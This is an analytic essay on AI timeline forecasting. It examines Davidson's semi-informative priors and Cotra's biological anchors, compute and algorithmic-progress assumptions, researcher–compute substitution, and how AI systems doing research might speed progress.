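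Half of the 15% depends on the assumption that training runs below 10²¹ FLOP had no chance of producing AGI. Davidson finds this plausible for someone who already thinks compute drives progress. But a forecaster who takes the lifetime anchor seriously has to allow that AGI might run on much less computing power than a brain, so she has to count the earlier failures as evidence. Averaging the four methods reflects uncertainty about which view is right.

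Davidson doesn't literally believe any of the biological hypotheses, and he admits that they depart from the spirit of his method, which was supposed to leave out estimates of how much computation AGI needs. He included them because their results were broadly similar to the others and seemed to make the findings more robust. This similarity is weaker support than it looks, because all four methods use the same two projections of compute to 2036, and the two with the highest results also share the same start and upper reference point.

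### What could justify equal weight

Forecasters usually choose a log-uniform distribution because they don't know the order of magnitude, which is also the usual reason for counting trials in percentage steps. That reason supports both models equally well, even though they treat failures in opposite ways.

In the trial model, each order of magnitude has the same unknown chance of success, and the forecaster lowers her estimate of that chance after every failure. In the log-uniform case, success is equally likely to come in any order of magnitude, so every failure raises the chance of success in each one that remains.

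| Orders of magnitude already tried above 10²¹ FLOP | Chance in the next one, evolutionary anchor | Chance in the next one, log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| 19 | 2.5% | 17% |

A log-uniform forecaster assumes that success will come somewhere between the start and end of the scale, so each equal stretch of the log scale that passes without success makes it more likely in the next. Someone who knows her keys are in one of twenty drawers can likewise be more hopeful about the next drawer after each empty one. The trial model treats the chance of success per trial as unknown, so failures lower the estimate of that chance, just as someone who has bought nineteen losing scratch cards should suspect that the odds are poor.

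Evolution produced human intelligence, so the amount of computation it took might be enough to develop AGI. A forecaster convinced by this has good reason to grow more hopeful as the untried range below that amount shrinks. Without a reason to think the upper end of the scale would be enough, Davidson warns, that end is arbitrary, and so is the probability given to each order of magnitude below it. The distribution also stops abruptly at 10⁴¹. The last order of magnitude below that point gets 4%, while the 20% above it isn't divided among orders of magnitude at all. This doesn't distort a forecast for 2036, when even the $100 billion run would be 11 orders of magnitude short of the upper end.

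Equal weight also makes a requirement between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP exactly as likely as one between 10³⁰ and 10³¹, which is strange. A forecaster who finds both extremes less believable than the middle could use a log-normal distribution, a bell curve over the logarithm of the requirement. She then needs a median and a standard deviation, measured in orders of magnitude, and she assumes that the requirement is as likely to be ten times the median as a tenth of it. Davidson mentions this option but didn't model it. The following figures apply it to his two compute projections, after ruling out requirements up to the 2020 record.

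| Median requirement | Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | AGI by 2036, $100 million | AGI by 2036, $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ FLOP | 7.8 | 16% | 33% |
| 10³¹ FLOP | 4 | 13% | 38% |
| 10³¹ FLOP | 2 | 2.3% | 31% |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 4 | 30% | 64% |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 4 | 3.5% | 15% |

Before the update, the distribution in the first row has its median in the middle of Davidson's range and 80% of its probability between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹. It gives nearly the same forecast as his log-uniform case for the smaller run and a somewhat higher one for the larger run, which comes close to the distribution's peak. With a distribution this wide, the choice between the two shapes makes little difference.

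A narrower bell curve makes the forecast more sensitive to where the scale is set. With a standard deviation of 4, moving the median down or up by a factor of a thousand changes the $100 billion forecast from 38% to 64% or 15%. The same shift in the upper end of the log-uniform range changed it from 28% to only 34% or 24%.

The log-normal also makes success in the next order of magnitude more likely as failures mount, even without a firm upper end. With a median of 10³¹ FLOP and a standard deviation of 4 orders of magnitude, that chance is 20% if developers have reached 10³¹ FLOP without success, and 52% if they have reached 10⁴¹. Davidson, crediting Fallenstein and Mennen, makes a similar objection to a normal distribution over time, which would have a forecaster grow more confident of success each year even after 500 years of failure. He thinks a log-normal over compute could be reasonable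 if the forecaster has an upper end to justify its thin tail. The forecaster also needs a reason to put the peak in a particular place, and not knowing the order of magnitude isn't a reason.

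## How the biological anchors model spreads probability over compute

Cotra looked to biology for reasons to expect some compute requirements more than others. She made six estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, with central values from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. She weighted these estimates and added them together, which produced a wide probability curve without much of a peak.

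### From a brain to a training run

Three of the six answers start from the computation that a human brain performs, which Cotra estimates at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She expects a model with 2020 algorithms to need about ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. A language model processes three or four words per subjective second, however fast its hardware runs.

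Next she estimates the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A typical neural network performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. She expects a model running at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second, partly because synapses fire about that often and people read about four words a second. A model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central figure is 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

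The training requirement follows from one formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

Here *F* is the FLOP per subjective second, *P* is the number of parameters, and *KP*^α is the number of data points needed for training. In a worked example she sets *K* to 1,700 and α to 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as much data. *H* is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. One second is enough for a model learning to predict the next word, but a model learning to run a company might need years.

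Cotra calls the horizon length, *H*, her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one subjective second to several years plausible. Since the training compute required is proportional to *H*, that range alone spreads the requirement over about eight orders of magnitude.

Her argument for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, and it was still far less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so developers would have to train it to be a good learner. Evolution produced good learners by selecting among animals whose generations lasted months or years. Finding out which of two models learns better could take a similar amount of experience.

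Short training horizons may still be enough. People can immediately reward behaviour that pays off later, as parents do with homework. Developers can build long chains of reasoning from short steps, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. If training needs a mixture of horizons, their average depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed fraction of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. A fraction of 0.8 gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes, while 0.2 gives 4.4 years.

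She also uses the formula to explain an absence. A model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person might need a horizon of one hour and a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's. Training it would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million in 2020, so it isn't surprising that nobody had done it. (The formula as printed uses 10¹¹ parameters, which would give nearly twenty times as much. Her result fits the 3 billion parameters she mentions just before.)

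For the main estimate she divides the possible horizons into three ranges, each log-uniform and each three orders of magnitude wide:

- Short: 1 second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds.
- Medium: 17 minutes to 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours.
- Long: 12 days to 32 years, with a median of one year. (Her text gives 8.8 hours as the lower end, but the stated width and median both fit 12 days.)

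With the medium range's central values, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra draws the inputs from distributions instead of fixing them, and her median is somewhat lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Her medians for short and long horizons are 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP. Of the inputs, only the horizon is log-uniform. Multiplying it by the other uncertain inputs smooths the sharp edges of its distribution, so the distribution of the training requirement peaks in the middle.

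### The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation in a brain from birth to age 32, the same 10²⁴ FLOP that Davidson used. Cotra sets her median a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, because models need far more data than people (AlphaStar, which plays the game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience) and because human artefacts generally take far more resources to produce than their natural counterparts. The distribution is log-normal with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, skewed towards higher requirements.

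The genome anchor keeps the brain's running computation but replaces the number of parameters with the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. With a log-uniform horizon of 1 to 32 years, the median is 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design anything so compact. She finds the anchor more plausible as a hint that only a small part of training needs long horizons, but even this reading troubles her because a mouse's genome is as large as a human's. By the same reasoning, a model that learns video games should have cost only about $2 million to train, but no one had built one.

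For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation per second in all nervous systems at a typical moment. She assumes 10²¹ creatures that each compute about as much as a nematode worm, or 10⁴ FLOP per second. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. This distribution is also log-normal, but skewed towards lower requirements. Cotra thinks researchers could improve on evolution, which had needlessly large populations and noisy signals of fitness. But she leaves the median at 10⁴¹ FLOP as a rough allowance for anything her estimate leaves out.

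Some of these distributions put probability on training runs that companies could already afford in 2020. Cotra reasons that if such runs were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model or come close. She therefore sets the probability below 10²³ FLOP to zero, makes no reduction above 10²⁷ FLOP, and reduces it progressively less as compute rises between the two. This removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution, 10% of the short-horizon one and less than 5% of the others.

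### Adding the pieces together

Cotra sets the weights from the top down. She is 90% sure that some version of her six hypotheses would be enough, and 80% sure that the long-horizon hypothesis or one that needs less compute would be. She then uses her judgment to split the 80% among those hypotheses, and says that other people's intuitions may differ.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement, after the cut | Where the shape comes from | Weight |
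|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | Log-normal, skewed upwards | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | Log-uniform horizon times other inputs | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | Log-uniform horizon times other inputs | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | Log-uniform horizon times other inputs | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | Log-uniform horizon times other inputs | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | Log-normal, skewed downwards | 10% |
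| More than any of these | None | Counted as no arrival this century | 10% |

Epoch AI gives 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones, which reverses the weights in her text.

A simplified version shows what the sum looks like. Replace each hypothesis with a log-normal centred on her median, with a standard deviation of 3.5 orders of magnitude. (That width is a guess, but it gives dates close to hers.)

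| Requirement | Probability | Per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP | 7% | 1.7% |
| 10²⁸ to 10³² | 20% | 5.0% |
| 10³² to 10³⁶ | 28% | 7.1% |
| 10³⁶ to 10⁴⁰ | 21% | 5.3% |
| 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴⁴ | 10% | 2.4% |

Across the middle twelve orders of magnitude, the summed distribution gives each one a probability between 5% and about 7%. A log-uniform distribution with the same total over that range would give each 5.8%. The medium-horizon curve alone would vary much more, from 11% at its peak to 2% at 10²⁸. The sum is roughly flat because the curves peak a few orders of magnitude apart and each is wide enough to fill the gaps. Unlike a log-uniform distribution, the sum declines gradually at both ends.

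Adding distributions like this makes sense if one hypothesis is right and the forecaster doesn't know which. The discussion of *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* raises another method, which treats the distributions as separate evidence about the same quantity and averages them, weighted by precision. Applied to the six simplified curves with equal precision, it would give one narrow curve around 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, with half its probability within a factor of ten of the centre. That would be hard to justify here because the hypotheses share the same estimate of the brain and disagree about what training has to accomplish, so they aren't six separate measurements of one quantity.

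### From compute to dates

To get dates, Cotra projects how much training compute a developer could afford. She assumes that a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that the largest run costs $1 billion, which makes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This was a good forecast, since Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that year. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumes that from then on the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The price levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.

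Halving a requirement through better algorithms has the same effect on the forecast as doubling the compute that developers can afford. Cotra states her requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms, so her scale measures effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. For the medium-horizon hypothesis, she assumes that better algorithms halve the requirement every two years.

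The probability gained in a year is then

**probability per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude gained per year**

After 2025, effective compute for medium-horizon models grows by 0.42 orders of magnitude a year, with 0.12 from cheaper hardware, 0.15 from higher spending and 0.15 from better algorithms. Where the curve places about 5% probability on each order of magnitude, each year adds roughly two percentage points. By 2036 the largest run has grown almost a thousandfold, to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Algorithmic gains since 2025 make that equivalent to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP for a medium-horizon model.

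The simplified version reproduces her published forecasts fairly well if it counts algorithmic gains from 2025, when her yearly projections start.

| Transformative AI by | 2031 | 2036 | 2052 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 10% | 18% | 50% | 78% |
| Simplified version | 11% | 21% | 54% | 78% |

Cotra rounds her median of 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The forecast rises slowly after the middle of the century, by only about half a percentage point a year in the simplified version, mainly because compute grows more slowly. Spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042, at roughly $400 billion a run if GDP grows by 3% a year, and after that only cheaper hardware, a larger economy and the remaining algorithmic gains raise the forecast. She also warns that the model overstates the probability for early years, when regulation or other unforeseen obstacles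 could delay progress, and understates it for later ones, when researchers may have found other routes.

Cotra's model gives a much lower chance of transformative AI by 2070 if spending grows and compute prices fall more slowly than she assumed. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaced some of her assumptions with forecasts from a Forecasting Research Institute tournament. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave median forecasts of $35 million for the most expensive training run of 2024, 8.4 years for spending to double, and 4.1 years for prices to halve. With those inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The simplified version gives 34% with those inputs and 71% with Cotra's own.

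The same superforecasters put that chance at 3.75% when asked directly, so most of their pessimism came from something else. Their forecast of spending growth was also much too low. At the rate they predicted, a training run as expensive as Grok 4's would have arrived in about 2056 instead of 2025.

### The rate of algorithmic progress

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was the ImageNet analysis behind Davidson's exchange rate, which implies a halving time of 16 months. Another review suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She assumed progress would be slower than on ImageNet, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative task that nobody has yet achieved.

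Her halving times are two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution hypotheses, three years for the short-horizon and genome hypotheses, and three and a half years for the lifetime hypothesis. She also assumed that algorithms could reduce the requirement in total by at most two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, three for the genome and medium-horizon hypotheses, four for the long-horizon hypothesis and five for the evolution hypothesis.

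Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective attributes most of the error in Cotra's dates to this part of the model. It relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check a later model by Davidson. By those figures, algorithms became three times as efficient each year, so the compute needed for a given result halved in under eight months. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold, whereas Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6-fold in total. For the years after 2025, Cotra assumed even slower growth, about 2.6-fold a year for medium horizons. Astral Codex Ten attributes the gap to the choice of benchmark, because researchers had already found the easy improvements for a simple image task but still had much to gain at the frontier.

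The next table changes only the algorithmic assumptions in the simplified version and counts gains from 2025.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Ceiling on the total gain | Transformative AI by 2036 | Median year, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None needed | 14% | 2071 |
| 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold (Cotra) | Cotra's | 21% | 2049 |
| Threefold | Cotra's | 30% | 2048 |
| Threefold | None | 48% | 2036 |
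| Sixfold | None | 69% | 2033 |

In the third row, moving to threefold progress brings the median forward by less than two years if her ceilings stay in place, because algorithms then use up the three orders of magnitude allowed for medium horizons in just over six years. Astral Codex Ten says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast very close to current expectations, but this is true only if the correction also removes the ceilings or raises them a lot. Her median therefore depends more on how far algorithms can go than on how fast they are improving now, and a trend over a few years is weak evidence about that limit.

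The requirements refer to 2020, so a forecaster who accepts the threefold rate should also count the gains from 2020 to 2025. Without ceilings, that moves the median from 2036 to 2033, and adding 3.6-fold growth in physical compute moves it to 2031. Crox reached a similar date, 2030, by putting Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's later model. But by 2031, that much compute would cost more than the 1% of GDP that Cotra allowed. These calculations also don't adjust for the absence of transformative AI since 2020. Doing so would make the dates somewhat later.

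Cotra used a single value for each of these rates. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, objected that this made the model overconfident, and he expected algorithms to improve faster than she assumed. He seems to have been right on both points. Her probability distribution over compute requirements is very wide, but for every hypothesis she treats the rate of progress along it as known.

### Whether the brain is a guide

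Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected the method itself in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that machines need not work the way brains do, so the brain's computation doesn't tell us how much they will need. On this view, adding more anchors doesn't help. He also expected researchers to find new methods that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could build by 1920.

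Holden Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make about how transformative AI will be developed. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he grants most of the weaknesses that critics point out but still finds the method useful for setting limits. If a training run as large as evolution would be enough, then the requirement is no higher than that, even if a shortcut exists. Yudkowsky's first point therefore doesn't refute the anchors when they are used as limits. But a limit is a much weaker claim than a median of 2052, which also requires believing the weights in the middle of the table.

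*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the 2026 retrospective, argues that rough estimates work well when each step is off by a factor of two or so, because errors in different directions partly cancel, but not when a step measures something irrelevant. It takes the nematodes as a sign that this has happened, because how much a worm computes had little to do with the appearance of human intelligence. It concludes that a method that produces such a number deserves less trust elsewhere.

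The retrospective's defence is that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon one barely changes the result. This holds for the median in the simplified version, which moves only from 2049 to 2047 when medium horizons get the whole 90%. But the probability of arrival by 2031 falls from 11% to 6%, so the lifetime and short-horizon weights matter to a reader who cares about the chance of a very early arrival.

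AI progress since 2020 has less clear implications for the anchors. Cotra's horizon measures how much experience it takes to evaluate a change during training, not how long a task the trained model can complete. Tests by the organisation METR find that AI systems can already complete tasks that take people hours. Astral Codex Ten considers the horizon of seconds ruled out because these systems have not transformed the world, but this confuses the two quantities. If a model learned mostly from short feedback and can now do hours of work, that is evidence that skills carry over from short tasks to long ones, which was one of Cotra's reasons for taking short horizons seriously. The lack of transformation does count against the idea that a short-horizon model of today's size is enough.

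Some recent progress also falls outside her unit, training FLOP. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* points to test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Its author estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, yet capabilities kept improving quickly. Each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the last. A commenter replies that the gain is limited, because long computations soon cost more than hiring a person. If the author is right, training FLOP understates how far AI has come, though not necessarily by much on a scale of orders of magnitude.

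Later models kept different parts of Cotra's framework. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* retains projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithms but drops the biology. It bounds the compute requirement with a method by Barnett and Besiroglu based on neural scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data. This avoids Yudkowsky's complaint about brains, but it assumes that the scaling laws hold far beyond the models they were fitted to. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's takeoff model kept Cotra's way of setting the requirement and added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043, still later than Cotra's own revised estimate of 2040.

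One objection went largely unnoticed until 2026. In a comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph points out that Cotra estimated the gap between brains and machines by comparing, among other things, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given nearly the same gap in 2000 or 2040. Her formula for training data comes from the neural networks of the time, so the objection doesn't apply to every part of the model. But if the base year could as easily be 2000 or 2040, the forecaster doesn't know when to start counting algorithmic gains. Twenty years of threefold annual improvement amount to 9.5 orders of magnitude, almost the whole distance between the short-horizon and evolution anchors.

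## Judging a unit by what it says drives progress

Cotra assumed that a large enough training run would produce transformative AI. Davidson left the cause of progress open, but each of his three units implies a view about it. A forecaster who counts calendar years assumes that AGI is just as likely to arrive by 2036 even if nobody ever trains a bigger model, while one who counts training compute assumes that AGI can't arrive without a bigger model. Forecasters probably have a view on these assumptions, though they may have no intuition about the chance of success per 1% increase in an input.

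### Three scenarios for 2027 to 2036

Suppose AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2027. The calendar count will then be 71 failed years. With the central inputs used so far, the research count will be 176 year-equivalents and, if Grok 4 is still the largest training run, the compute count will be about 228. The chance of AGI in the ten years from 2027 to 2036 is again *m*/(*b* + *n* + *m*), with *b* at 299.

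In the table, "keeps its pace" means growth of 11% a year for the number of researchers and fivefold a year for training compute.

| What happens from 2027 to 2036 | Counting years | Counting research effort | Counting training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute stops growing, research keeps its pace | 2.6% | 5.0% | 0% |
| The number of researchers stops growing, compute keeps its pace | 2.6% | 3.4% | 13% |
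| Both keep their pace | 2.6% | 5.0% | 13% |

The calendar count gives the same answer in every row. The research count falls by only a third when the field stops growing, because its existing researchers keep working. At 11% growth, one year's work is about a tenth of all the work done so far, so ten more years with the same number of researchers roughly double the total. That is worth 16.5 year-equivalents, compared with 24.8 if growth continues.

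The compute count falls to zero because only new records count as trials. Davidson would have preferred to count the total compute used in AI research, which keeps rising even if developers only repeat last year's work. If that total had been growing fivefold a year and annual use then stayed constant, the total would be nine times as large after ten more years, and the chance of AGI would be 1.9%. A forecaster who finds 0% absurd may be objecting to the measure rather than to the idea that compute drives progress.

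The 13% is hard to believe for a different reason. If compute grew fivefold a year for ten years, the largest run would be about ten million times as big as Grok 4's. Even if compute per dollar improved by 49% a year, that run would cost about $90 trillion, roughly three times the annual output of the United States. At 2.5-fold growth a year, which developers might be able to afford, the compute count gives 7.6%.

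### Why the record can't settle it

Time, research and compute have all risen together since 1956. If the number of researchers and the compute record each grow at a constant rate, their logarithmic counts are fixed multiples of the number of years. Even with perfect data on AI progress, we then couldn't tell whether time, research or compute was responsible for it.

The absence of AGI is also weak evidence for choosing between the units. With *b* at 299, the chance of reaching 2027 without AGI was 81% on the calendar count, 63% on the research count and 57% on the compute count. That outcome was therefore only 1.4 times as likely on the calendar count as on the compute count.

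The compute record rose 1.9-fold a year on average between 1956 and 2020 and has risen about fivefold a year since. Faster progress in recent years would not by itself show that compute drives progress, because leading developers were also hiring quickly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that research staff and experimental compute at these companies each grew about threefold a year. They measure the growth of research effort by averaging the two growth rates, weighted by spending. When both rates are threefold, the average is threefold whatever the weights, so this history is consistent with either staff or compute mattering most.

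Algorithms raise a similar difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Perhaps better algorithms only bring gains with more compute, in which case a freeze on compute would soon stall algorithmic progress too. Or perhaps researchers looked for methods that suit large models because they expected large models, and would have found other methods if compute had stood still.

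A long slowdown in one input would distinguish between these explanations. If the compute record stalled for five years while the field kept hiring, and AI systems improved as quickly as before, counting only compute would be hard to justify. Comparing fields or companies whose staff and compute grew at different rates could also help. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers give teams randomised amounts of labour and experimental compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

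All of these tests need a measure of progress short of AGI, which Davidson's method deliberately leaves out. The forecaster therefore has to use information from outside the prior to choose the prior's unit.

### What a slowdown in compute might do

One such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that its growth is proportional to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth.

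In their model, a system's time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve according to Jones's equation, with experimental compute replacing researchers as the input. After a while, algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to experimental compute. Both parts of effective compute then follow the growth of compute, and so does the time horizon.

The history they use has the same confounding problem, since OpenAI's compute and its systems' time horizons both grew exponentially. Their more informative test compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the training algorithms were nearly the same. Time horizon rose with training compute along a fairly straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. They estimate that ten times the compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

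This shows that compute helps when algorithms stay fixed, which is some evidence against counting only years or only researchers. The main model has no researchers in it, so it assumes, rather than shows, that algorithms would stop improving if compute stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues point out that this assumption also rules out AI systems driving rapid progress through better software alone. The test is small, and they estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

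They also tried a version that includes researchers. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The relationship is linear, so stopping compute growth entirely would eventually cut time horizon growth by about 90%. This result is much closer to the compute column of the scenario table than to the others.

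To model a milder slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, AI systems reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The delay is seven years for systems that have to succeed 80% of the time, whereas a forecaster who counts years would expect no delay in either case.

### Can researchers replace compute?

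The effect of a compute freeze depends on how well researchers can make up for the missing compute. They might design cleverer experiments and learn more from small ones, or they might run out of ways to test their ideas. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a firm that minimizes costs raises its compute per researcher by σ%. One input can largely replace the other when σ is above 1, but the scarcer input limits progress when σ is near zero.

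Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, though the periods they list add up to 25. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms used much more of it per employee. A simple regression gives a σ of 2.58, which means researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

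Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute, so a firm can have far more compute without being able to run more experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

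The data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The number of large experiments a firm can run is the ratio of these two quantities, so in the second version it never changes. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the estimate badly wrong. The first version is also uncertain, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below 1, when they calculated compute prices differently.

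### A joint unit

Davidson suggested a compromise for future work but didn't build it. A trial would be a 1% increase in

*A* = *L*^α × *C*^(1 − α)

where *L* is labour and *C* is compute. He left open how to choose the first-trial probability. If *L* is cumulative research, his exchange rate of *X* = 5 already implies that α is 5/6, since *X* is the ratio of the two weights.

Other evidence points to lower values of α. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.67 for OpenAI, though it weighs staff against experimental compute instead of the largest training run. If a company minimises its costs, each input's weight should equal its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put α at about 1/3.

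The next table shows the three scenarios for all three values. In every case *b* is 299, and labour and equipment in a typical research field are both assumed to grow by 4.3% a year.

| Weight on research, α | Chance of AGI before 2027 | 2027 to 2036, compute stops growing | Researchers stop growing | Both keep their pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 53% | 3.1% | 11% | 12% |
| 2/3 | 62% | 2.0% | 15% | 15% |
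| 1/3 | 73% | 0.7% | 19% | 19% |

With the joint unit, a compute freeze no longer makes AGI impossible, but it still cuts the chance of AGI by about three quarters or more. Freezing the number of researchers hardly changes it. Compute has only a sixth of the weight, but it accounts for most of the coming trials because it grows so much faster than research.

The second column shows a problem with the lower values of α. A forecaster who used α = 1/3 in 1956 would have given AGI a 73% chance of arriving before 2027. She should either doubt that weight or pair it with a larger *b*, since the value of 299 came from fields whose equipment never grew like this. There are no data from fields with such growth to show how much larger *b* should be.

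The formula also assumes that σ is exactly 1, because only then do the weights stay fixed. In the general model that Whitfill and Wu use, the exchange rate varies with the amount of compute per researcher:

*X* is proportional to (*L*/*C*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

At σ = 1 the exponent is zero and *X* is constant. If their first estimate of σ, 2.58, applied to Davidson's inputs, *X* would fall by a factor of four each time compute per researcher rose tenfold, and compute would soon account for nearly all progress. If σ were 0.5, *X* would rise tenfold, and extra compute would soon add almost nothing without more researchers. Even a σ slightly different from 1 would make a fixed α misleading over the whole record since 1956. The joint unit is most useful for short forecasts, where the ratio changes less.

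### When AI systems do the research

The research count is based on the assumption that researchers are people. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The figures are also self-reported by one company, and they measure Claude's share of work led rather than its share of results.

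On a generous reading, the figure means that AI systems did 26% of the whole field's work, on top of what people did. Total research each year would then be 1.35 times the human part, and a year would count as about 3.3 year-equivalents instead of 2.5. Counting AI labour therefore makes little difference to the forecast so far.

Growth in the number of AI researchers would make a much bigger difference. Whitfill and Wu model that number as the effective compute available to run them divided by the compute each one needs, so more chips mean more researchers. If AI systems took over the work completely in 2027 and their number then grew 2.5-fold a year, the research count would give a 26% chance of AGI by 2036 instead of 5.0%. Each doubling of compute would eventually double research, and the two units would become a single unit with an *X* of about 1. But an AI system that can fully replace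 a researcher, at no higher cost, is most of the way to AGI as Davidson defines it. The calculation therefore fits the final period before AGI better than a whole decade starting in 2027.

Counting each AI system as one researcher may also overstate how much AI systems contribute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that all need doing. Better technology lets the same compute do more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. While some of those tasks remain, even a million AI systems doing the other tasks can't make up for them. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, which could hold research back further.

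Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's help with research is now strong enough for progress to speed up even if staff and compute stop growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort rises, which they put at about 1
- how much research effort rises for each extra point of capability
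- how many points of capability better algorithms add, which they put at about 6.5 for each unit of growth in the logarithm of efficiency

Progress speeds up by itself if the product is above 1, so each point of capability has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity after its models improved by 16 points, which is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high and conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, but they expect the effect to get stronger.

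The margin is small, though. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. The tenfold rate would lower the threshold to about 7%, which the fourfold gain would pass. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, comes to 4.4% per point and would miss both thresholds.

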